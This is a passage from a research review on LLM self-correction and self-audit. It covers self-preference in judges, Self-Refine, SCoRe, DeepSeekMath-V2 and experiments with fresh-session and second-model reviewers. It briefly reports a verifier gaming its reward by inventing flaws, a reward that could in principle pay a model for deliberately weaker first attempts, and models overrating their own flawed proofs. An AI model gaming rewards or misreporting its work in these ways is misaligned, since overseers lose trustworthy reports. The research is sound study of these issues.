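| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The authors were 5.1 percentage points less likely than the fresh models to reject an edit, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.9 points less likely to 2.7 points more likely. This would rule out a strong tendency to defend one's own draft if both groups were equally strict in general. But the fresh model always came from a different family, so the comparison mixes authorship with how strict each model is. The authors' rejection rates are all close to 15%, while those of the fresh models range from 8.8% to 43.6%. If the fresh models were generally stricter, that difference could hide a real reluctance among the authors to accept edits. A better test would give each draft to a new session of the model that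 wrote it.

An earlier pilot by Guey and Bougault kept the judge the same and changed only a sentence about who had written the draft. Models accepted 44.3% of the edits to drafts labelled as their own and 43.5% of the edits to drafts labelled as another model's. Using the same judge avoids the problem that some judges are stricter than others, but the pilot used only 11 drafts and tested a label rather than real authorship.

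GPT-4o mini classified 38 of the authors' 39 rejections as objections to a flaw in the edit and one as a preference for the original. One rejected edit added a required name to a limerick but spoiled the rhyme. The program checked only the listed instructions, so some of these rejections may have been sensible. But a model's stated reason isn't proof of why it rejected an edit.

In this experiment, these mid-tier models did not obviously resist small, specific fixes. The result is weaker evidence about self-audit, because the models didn't have to find the problem themselves. The edit already pointed to it and supplied a solution, much as the opposing answer did for the people who judged their own disguised arguments.

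### Preferring one's own answers

A larger body of research tests whether a model used as a judge prefers its own answers to those of other models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is an influential early paper on this self-preference. According to Khullar and colleagues' summary, it found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and that recognition was linked to preference. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) offer familiarity as another explanation. Judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, and a model's own text is predictable to it almost by definition.

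These studies compare different texts, so a model might prefer its own answer because the answer is better. In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, seven of the ten judges gave their own unlabelled selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. The overall preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

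Researchers have found several ways to remove the effect of answer quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank that a model gives its own medical answer with the average rank that outside judges give it. On hard questions, a judge may also choose its own wrong answer by chance because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore checks whether a judge favours its own wrong answer more than a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. According to Chae and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to this uncertainty.

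The bias that remains after such adjustments can be for or against a model's own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own, 9 favoured those of others, and 3 showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers.

Self-preference and poor self-audit are also separate problems. A model could find every error in its own answer and still prefer it to a competing one, or it could have no preference between two answers and miss the same error in both.

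### Judging one's own reasoning about sound

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested error-finding more directly. The researchers collected 3,872 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that six models had written about audio clips, and marked the wrong steps using labels from two other models and human review. They then had models judge each step, and compared how well the six judged their own reasoning and each other's.

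Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B did better on their own reasoning, and the other four did worse. Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the best critics overall among the openly released models, had the largest deficits. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that makes a wrong assumption while reasoning tends to accept it again when judging. Such correlated errors could occur even without any sign of who wrote the text.

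But the comparison does not hold the text fixed. A strong model may score worse on its own reasoning because its mistakes are subtler and harder for any critic to find. Comparing its score with those of equally good critics on the same reasoning would help show whether the model is worse at judging its own work or the work is harder to judge.

### Why the results differ

The findings conflict most for reasoning models. In Tsui's tests, these models had little or no blind spot, and some recovered more often from errors in their own turn than in the user's. Yet Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning models also rate their finished work too leniently. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason more before it rated the security of its code made no consistent difference.

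The timing of the check may explain this. Training on long reasoning with corrections teaches a model to notice mistakes while it works toward an answer. By the time someone asks for a rating, the model has finished its answer, and its earlier doubts may no longer be in the input. When errors were in its own turn, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached the right answer in 84.5% of cases in its reasoning mode and 10.4% in its ordinary mode, although both modes use the same weights. If this habit of noticing mistakes doesn't carry over between modes, it may not carry over to a later audit either. A direct test of this explanation would give the same models the same errors in unfinished working and in finished answers, but nobody has run one.

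The source of the errors also matters. An inserted mistake can contradict what the model would have written, so the model may only need a prompt such as "Wait" to notice it. A model's own mistake was already likely enough for the model to write it. This explains why moving an inserted error can help a lot, while moving a real one often helps little. But it doesn't explain the results for patches in Khullar and colleagues' study, where the errors were real and moving them still helped a lot. Those models could apparently recognise many of their failures, perhaps because they were more capable than the small models that Tsui tested on their own errors.

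Guey and Bougault suggest that bias also depends on the task, and is greater in open-ended judgements of quality than in tasks with a checkable answer. This fits the findings that labels shifted scores for story ingredients but had no clear effect on simple edits. The results for code fit less well, since tests can settle whether a patch works. But the rater had no test results and had to form an overall impression of the patch, while an author deciding on an edit had one specific change to consider. Having something definite to check may therefore protect a model's judgement more than the existence of a right answer does.

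## Experiments in which a model revises its own work

The most direct test of a self-audit is to compare a model's results before and after it reviews its own answer. Early studies reported everything from large gains to large losses, partly because some gave the model help during the review that it hadn't had when it wrote the first answer.

### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model draft, criticise and revise, with a separate prompt for each job:

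1. The model writes a first draft.
2. It writes feedback on the draft. Examples in the prompt encourage it to point to a specific passage and propose a specific change.
3. It rewrites the draft, with all the earlier drafts and feedback still in its input.

The model repeats the last two steps until the draft meets a condition set for the task, up to a maximum of four times. For example, a model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. It generates feedback that this is slow and that the program could use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead, and the next draft uses it. The procedure needs no training.

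Madaan and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and found an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's scores were:

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Making code readable | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Writing a text that uses up to 30 given concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
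| Making code faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The scores for dialogue, sentiment and acronyms record which version people or GPT-4 preferred, while the mathematics score is the share of problems solved.

Math scores hardly improved because the models rarely found their own errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When the models had outside information about whether their current answer was wrong, scores rose by more than 5 points.

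On other tasks, the content of the feedback did matter. ChatGPT scored 43.2% at reversing sentiment with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and zero with none. The difference was smaller for acronyms. GPT-3.5 improved from 41.6% to 56.4% with specific feedback, but it reached 48.0% by rewriting without any feedback, so over two-fifths of the gain came from trying again. People also preferred ChatGPT's refined outputs to all four separate first drafts, which suggests that extra attempts don't fully explain the improvement.

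Madaan and colleagues read through 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation. The feedback gave the wrong location for the error in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

### Weak first drafts

Some of the gains came from an unclear first prompt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noted that the first prompt in the concepts task did not clearly tell the model to use every concept, but the feedback step asked it to identify the missing ones. In the original experiment, ChatGPT's score rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues made the instruction explicit in the first prompt, a version of the same model scored 81.8% on its first draft, and Self-Refine lowered this to 75.1%.

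Jiang and colleagues reran several of the tasks for *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* and found that some scores were easy to raise without a real improvement. In the concepts task, the model often just made its text longer, which could bring in more concepts even if it ignored the feedback. In the readability task, it gave variables longer and more descriptive names. When asked to choose between a refined version and the previous one, models chose the refined version 46.5% to 58.7% of the time, depending on the task. Those choices are weak evidence that the revisions were no better, because Jiang and colleagues also argue that models choose badly among their own outputs. In Madaan's experiments, people who compared versions without knowing which was which preferred the refined ones.

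### Being told which answers are wrong

Two other methods from 2023, RCI and Reflexion, also seemed to show large gains in reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that both used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model revised only its wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again, for up to two rounds:

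| | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Two rounds, no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, questions combining several facts | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, questions combining several facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

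Without the correct answers, every gain turned into a loss. Using them had reduced the damage rate to zero and given the model information it would not normally have. On a multiple-choice question, being asked to try again rules out the first answer, so even a random second guess would raise the score.

The largest drop was on common-sense questions, where GPT-3.5's accuracy halved after a single round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them. The wording of the request probably contributed too, because telling the model to "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some.

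To check this, the researchers tried three other prompts, including one saying that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics still fell sharply, from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds. GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91%, a loss of only one or three questions out of 200. The results are good evidence that asking for a review didn't help GPT-4 Turbo in mathematics, but weak evidence that it did harm. Huang and colleagues also limit their conclusion to reasoning, and accept that models may be able to improve the style or safety of a response.

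### The survey of 2024

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, examined studies published up to May 2024 and found faults in several well-known papers. Some used correct answers during the model's review. Others began with a first response that a better prompt could easily have improved. For example, studies of removing harmful content often did not ask the model to avoid such content in its first response.

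After setting such studies aside, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major work had shown a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program. It also worked after training on large amounts of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples.

Experiments have found that models can correct their own work on tasks where checking is clearly easier than answering. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, the model can list several names and then check each person's birthplace separately. If a puzzle asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the model can check its answer by calculating the result.

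Kamoi and colleagues identify feedback as the bottleneck, since models could usually improve a response when the feedback was reliable. Later experiments support the view that models often judge their own answers poorly, but they also show that good feedback isn't always enough to make a model correct an error.

### Why choosing among one's own answers is hard

The *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* experiments, in which models gained almost nothing by picking from their own answers, help to explain the poor feedback. Jiang and colleagues first tried better prompts, giving LLaMA 2 chat models two or three times as many worked examples of choosing an answer, or examples with explanations. Neither change reliably made the models' picks better than random choice.

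Making the wrong answers less plausible worked much better. The researchers replaced each wrong candidate on trivia questions with a correct answer to a different question, and multiplied or divided wrong answers in mathematics by 100. The models chose better on both tasks, and on trivia questions they beat the random draw by a wide margin. So the models could follow the instruction to choose, and much of their difficulty came from how plausible their own errors were. This is another reason tests with injected errors can overstate how well a model audits its own work.

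Stronger models tended to choose slightly better. GPT-4 Turbo improved from 93.6% to 94.3% in mathematics and from 77.4% to 79.1% on questions that invite common misconceptions, though neither gain was statistically significant.

Two models with a different kind of pretraining, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, gained more. They learned to reconstruct missing or corrupted text instead of only predicting what comes next. On trivia questions, their picks beat random draws by 5.8 and 4.2 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ordinary next-token training may improve writing more than judging, but they warn that the training data differed too. The two models were also much weaker than GPT-4 Turbo in mathematics, so this explanation is tentative.

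### Correcting an error in a known place

Tyen and colleagues separated finding a mistake from correcting it by telling PaLM 2 which step of its own solution contained the first error. The model kept everything before that step and rewrote the step with more randomness. If the new step was identical to the old one, it tried again, up to eight times in total. It then continued from the new step to a new answer.

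Some solutions reached the right answer despite a faulty step, so rewriting could also do damage. To see how much the location helped, the researchers repeated the experiment with a random one:

| Task | Repair rate, true location | Damage rate, true location | Repair rate, random location | Damage rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
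| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 18.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets in order | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

Using the true location of the error raised the repair rate on every task, but the model still left 56% to 82% of its wrong answers wrong. The paper's claim that models "can correct" errors therefore holds only for some errors. "Correct" also overstates what the model did, which was to rewrite a step until it came out differently, without having to explain what was wrong.

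By the break-even rule, rewriting the faulty step in object-tracking problems would help a model that starts below about 87% accuracy. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. These forecasts are rough because most of the damage rates are based on only about 45 correct answers per task.

Models still struggled to find the error without help. Tyen and colleagues estimate that a checker would need to identify the right step about 60% to 70% of the time for this method to work. Asking models to check every step separately made them more likely to report mistakes in solutions that had none, perhaps because each extra question is another chance for a false alarm. The researchers then trained a small model to find mistakes, holding out each of the five tasks in turn for testing and training on the other four.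 It beat the larger PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its best score was only 37.7%.

### Models that resist correct feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares some authors with *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested what happens when the feedback is as good as possible. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, was given the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. It explained what was wrong with each failed attempt, and a filter removed the final answer from its explanation. The model being tested then tried again, for up to ten rounds. Models revised only their wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall.

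Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below what perfect use of the feedback would have given on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points below it on graduate-level science questions. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gap there is roughly five to seven problems.

Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model failed to use feedback that was clear and accurate, though unclear or mistaken feedback explained some. Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten rounds, with and without extended reasoning. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to Claude's failure to use good feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's classifications in 96% of a sample.

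Better feedback helped. On the AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But on multiple-choice tests, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those were wrong.

Accuracy levels off in these results, whereas in the simple theory of repeated rounds it approaches 100% if the damage rate is zero and the repair rate stays fixed. The plateau suggests that the questions still unsolved after several rounds have a repair rate close to zero.

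The researchers couldn't find the cause. Models were no more resistant when they had been confident in their first answer, when the subject was familiar, or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Discarding answers that had already failed and choosing from new ones raised accuracy, so repetition was part of the problem. The experiments leave open the possibility that failed attempts, which stay in the model's input, make similar ones more likely.

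### Why simple training produces no corrections

Tsui proposes that models rarely correct themselves because they seldom saw corrections in training. If so, the obvious remedy is to train them on examples of correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answered a mathematics problem, received a standard message that there might be an error, and answered again. Before this training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

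The researchers first collected cases in which the model had changed a wrong answer to a right one, and trained it to imitate them. Its accuracy still fell from 55.4% to 41.2% when it revised its answers, because none of the examples showed when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which both attempts were right removed the loss, but revision then raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Another method paired wrong answers with right ones from separate attempts, which gave a gain of 1.8 points. When the researchers also added pairs in which both answers were right, the model's second attempt was right on exactly the same problems as its first.

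One problem was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed which mistakes the model made. It became better at correcting the old ones and worse at correcting its new ones. The same happened in programming. Training on the paired examples raised a Gemini 1.0 Pro model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Success at correcting other models' errors therefore doesn't show that a model can correct its own.

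The other failure was that models learned to leave their answers almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded attempts more likely, didn't prevent this. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded a model for a correct second answer, both answers improved, but the difference between them didn't grow. A model can earn this reward by correcting its first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Repetition is easier to learn and can score equally well on the training problems, but only correction helps with a new problem that the model gets wrong at first.

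### The two stages of SCoRe

Kumar and colleagues designed a method called SCoRe to make repeating the first answer less rewarding. In the first stage, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. Because the model can't earn more simply by answering better the first time, it has to learn to improve its answer on the second attempt.

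The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

apart from a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. The number α sets the size of the bonus and should ideally be more than 1. With an invented value of 2, the rewards are:

| First answer | Second answer | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
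|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

With the bonus, changing a right answer to a wrong one earns less than giving two wrong answers. But a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers, so a model could in principle raise its reward by making its first attempts worse. The results show little sign of this. In mathematics, first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

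Kumar and colleagues report how many of all the problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Dividing by the number of right or wrong first answers gives the repair and damage rates on their 500 test problems:

| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
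| Paired examples | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Most of the improvement from SCoRe came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model rarely made that mistake, but it corrected only about one wrong answer in seven.

After training, revising raised the model's score by 4.4 points. The paper's headline figure of 15.6% is larger because it also counts the 11.2 points that revising lost before training. A stricter comparison is with a model that Kumar and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to answer once. That model reached 61.8% on its first attempt, so training for self-correction added 2.6 points to the best single answer, or 13 problems out of 500. Both stages of training contributed to the gain from revising, which fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

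In programming, a model trained with SCoRe raised its accuracy from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, compared with a rise from 53.7% to 56.7% before training. The model had trained on a different set of programming problems. The training covered only one round of revision, so the results don't show whether further rounds would help.

### Rewarding an honest assessment

SCoRe rewards a better answer without requiring the model to judge whether its first answer was right. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained this judgement directly on mathematical proofs, where a correct final result doesn't guarantee valid reasoning. Their model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

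The verifier gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. Shao and colleagues trained it on proofs that mathematicians had scored. At first, it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that weren't there. They therefore trained another checker to judge whether the reported flaws were real.

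The model that wrote proofs then had to add its own assessment, with a score on the same scale. Its reward, provided that it followed the required format, was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its assessment)

The accuracy of its own score is 1 minus the difference from the verifier's score. If the assessment is otherwise sound, the possible rewards include:

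| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The model receives some reward for admitting that its proof is flawed and none for falsely claiming success. A correct proof receives much more, so the best strategy is to find and repair any flaws before finishing. However, the reward depends on the verifier. If the model and the verifier both miss the same flaw, the proof receives full reward and training reinforces the error.

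Shao and colleagues let the model revise its proofs of 31 olympiad-level problems until it gave itself a perfect score or had made eight attempts. Average quality improved substantially as they allowed more attempts. When the model picked the best of 32 proofs by its own scores, its picks were also much better than average, unlike those in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. However, the team measured these gains with its own verifier, and the model that wrote the proofs had started as a copy of a verifier. Both could miss the same errors, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

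Mathematicians did grade the model's competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The search that produced these results began with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 reviews of each proof. Shao and colleagues did not report results for a model trained without the reward for honest assessment, so it's unclear how much that reward contributed.

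### Checks inside a reasoning model's working

Reasoning models write phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" without a separate prompt to review their work. A model can write these phrases, which suggest self-audit, and then simply confirm its answer.

*First Try Matters* (2025) compares the accuracy of the first possible answer a model states in its working with the accuracy of its final answer. After testing eight models, it concludes that the first answer largely determines the final one. The models also distributed their checks poorly. They stated an answer early on easier problems and then reviewed it repeatedly, but on harder problems they spent more of their working reaching a first answer and reviewed it less.

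Checks may still be useful. The comparison begins only when an answer appears, so it leaves out any mistakes the model corrected before then. Most of the benefit may come from those earlier corrections. Tsui's reasoning models often recovered from errors in unfinished solutions, which is compatible with their rarely changing an answer they have already stated.

*FoE* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models write further solutions to the same problem. The later solutions contained fewer checks, and those checks were less complete and thorough. Models often questioned a step and then carried on without resolving the doubt. In later solutions, they more often refused to make a correction or made one that was not genuine.

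Models may benefit more from reconsidering an answer when prompted than from doing so spontaneously. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), spontaneous changes of approach were rare and didn't reliably help, even when the model was uncertain. When the researchers ran each problem again with a cue to reconsider, accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains where the model had been less certain. The same cue added less than half a percentage point on crosswords and almost nothing on a puzzle the models hardly ever solved.

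Unlike Tsui's test of an added "Wait", this one included problems the model had answered correctly, so the gain already accounts for any correct answers the model changed to wrong ones. But the model's initial accuracy was low, which left many errors to fix. The extra reasoning could also have helped regardless of the cue's wording.

### How the older findings have held up

Huang and colleagues measured losses in models from 2023, so their figures shouldn't serve as estimates for current ones. Their broader point, that asking a model to review its work can damage right answers, has held up better. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sorts questions by how often a model's sampled answers were right before it reflected. On questions of medium difficulty that require several facts, reflection helped when most or all of the answers were wrong. It often did harm when half or more were right, except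 at around 75%. On hard questions, it did harm only when every answer was right.

This is roughly what the break-even rule predicts, but the rule is hard to use in practice because a user can see whether several answers agree but not whether they are right. A model that gives the same answer every time might be correct, or it might be repeating a misconception, in which case a review would be worth the risk.

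Models newer than those Tyen and colleagues tested also have trouble locating errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) finds that models struggle to identify the first wrong step in a student's solution even when they are shown a correct solution. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, could sometimes name the exact step where an error occurred. However, its test used short arithmetic and algebra problems with a single injected error, which should be easier to spot than a model's own errors.

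Models can be trained to correct some of their own reasoning errors, so the claim that they cannot is too strong. Like SCoRe, *REIN* (2026) provides evidence of this. In its method, a model reflects on a draft and may withhold its answer. The model repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and turned only 22 of 2,454 right drafts wrong (0.9%). At these rates, revision would help any model that starts below about 92% accuracy. The repair rate is only slightly higher than the 9.7% that Gemini 1.5 Flash managed in mathematics before SCoRe training, but the *REIN* model turned right drafts wrong at about a thirtieth of Gemini's rate. This comparison is approximate because the tasks and models differ. The *REIN* model also gave no substantive answer in 262 cases, most of which began with a wrong or unreliable draft. When the model can't repair an error, withholding the answer at least keeps a false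 one from reaching the user.

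## Experiments with a fresh session or a second model as critic

A fresh session changes only what the reviewing model reads. A second model also has different training and may be a better or worse reviewer than the model that wrote the work. Most experiments change more than one of these factors at once, so they are more useful for comparing procedures than for explaining why one works.

### The same model in a fresh session

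*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Five errors were then injected into each piece, making 150. For example, a program for counting business days counted Saturdays, and a talk credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created.

Claude reviewed every piece under four conditions, three times each:

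| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the user's original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

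(The F1 column averages the scores of individual reviews, so it differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the other two columns.)

The fresh session clearly beat the second review in the same session, but its 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review was not statistically significant. On this evidence, someone who plans to review only once has little reason to expect much from a new session.

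The low score of the second review may partly reflect its instructions. The prompt in Song's experiment script told Claude that it might have missed something and asked it to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned. A model that follows this instruction may leave out errors it has already reported, which lowers the second list's score. Combining the lists is fairer. In the first run, two same-session reviews together found 53 of the 150 errors, and two fresh-session reviews together found 64. That still favours fresh sessions, but they did unusually well in that run.

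### How an audit of the records weakened the claim

The first version of *Cross-Context Review* claimed that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song had tested only the first run for significance and stated that the ranking held in all three. In fact, the fresh session came first only once:

| F1 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, once | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (later excluded) |
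| Fresh session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Song later re-examined the records and found that, in the third run of single same-session reviews, 92% of the defect descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output, and excluded the run. This raised the average for same-session review from 24.5% to 27.1%, and the p-value for its comparison with the fresh session from 0.043 to 0.26, so the difference is statistically significant only if that run is included. The other records of Claude's reviews also lack the raw output, so Song describes them as unverified.

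The scoring adds more uncertainty. A program matched each reported defect to the injected errors by line number, keywords and type. A matching line number was enough on its own, so a reviewer could get credit for criticising the right line for the wrong reason. A reported defect that was real but not injected counted as a false alarm. The program also searched for Korean keywords, but many fresh-session reviews were in English, so it may have missed some of the errors they found.

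This benefit was small and uncertain, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that models were much better at ranking their own patches in a new context. The difference may come from the tasks. Song asked for specific defects and their locations, which gave Claude something definite to look for even in the original conversation, while Khullar and colleagues asked for an overall rating. Song's experiment also used only 30 pieces of work, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

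### Adding a second model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed them with and without the original request. Arranging the F1 scores by reviewer and information makes it easier to see what changed:

| Reviewer, always in a fresh session | The work only | The work and the request |
|---|---|---|
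| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author) | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest score, but none of the second models differed significantly from Claude reviewing alone in a fresh session. If being a different model were a large advantage in itself, all three should have beaten Claude comfortably in both columns, but only GPT-5.4 did. This suggests that the reviewer's ability matters more than whether it is a different model, although Song tested only one model at each level of ability and so can't separate ability from other differences between the models.

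Combining the two models seemed more promising. One fresh-session review by Claude and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two fresh-session Claude reviews. However, GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors in that run, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 pieces with complete records, the mixed pair found 56.6% of the errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4%, a difference of 4.1 points that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Most of the benefit of replacing the second Claude review may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

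The two models found partly different errors. Of the 85 errors in their combined list, both found 35, Claude alone found 21, and GPT-5.4 alone found 29. If their successes had been independent, both would have found only about 24 of the same errors, and together they would have found about 96. The overlap was larger because some errors were easier for both models, much as some inputs were harder for all of Knight and Leveson's students. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only to 58.0%.

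The best sign that a different model notices different things is in the tutorial results. All six conditions with a second model scored between 30.1% and 42.1%, while all four with Claude scored between 17.4% and 24.5%. Reviewer strength is unlikely to explain the gap, since even Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Claude. The language problem doesn't explain it either, because Claude's same-session reviews were in Korean and also scored low. On code, Claude in a fresh session did best, with 40.7%. These comparisons involve only ten pieces each, and Song did not test them for significance.

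A second model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song used a keyword search to attribute 187 of the second models' 1,995 false alarms to such gaps. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a tool or feature as non-existent, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data.

The exact figure of 56.7% is unreliable for several reasons. It comes from the first run, when Claude's fresh-session reviews found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two runs. Depending on which runs are paired, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. GPT-5.4 ran inside a program that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it could access. None of GPT-5.4's reports mentions the answer key, but the model may still have read it. Song also left out 14 failed calls to the second models, so the scores cover only reviews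 that finished properly.

All the errors were injected into one model's work. As a partial check, Song used existing reviews of 649 wrong responses with natural errors. Pairing a same-model review with one by Claude 3 Opus raised recall by only 0.5 points over two same-model reviews (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). This result doesn't support the main finding, but it doesn't count heavily against it either, because the reviews came from models of early 2024 and only judged whether a whole response contained an error.

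### Checks within and across model families

Lu and colleagues compared many more models, testing 37 on nine benchmarks. Their main comparison used 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model solved the problems and judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

Verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy from keeping only the accepted answers, was smallest when models checked their own answers and greatest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

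To see whether resemblance could explain this, the researchers measured how similar the solutions of 12 models were, using a program that turns each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own, both within and across model families.

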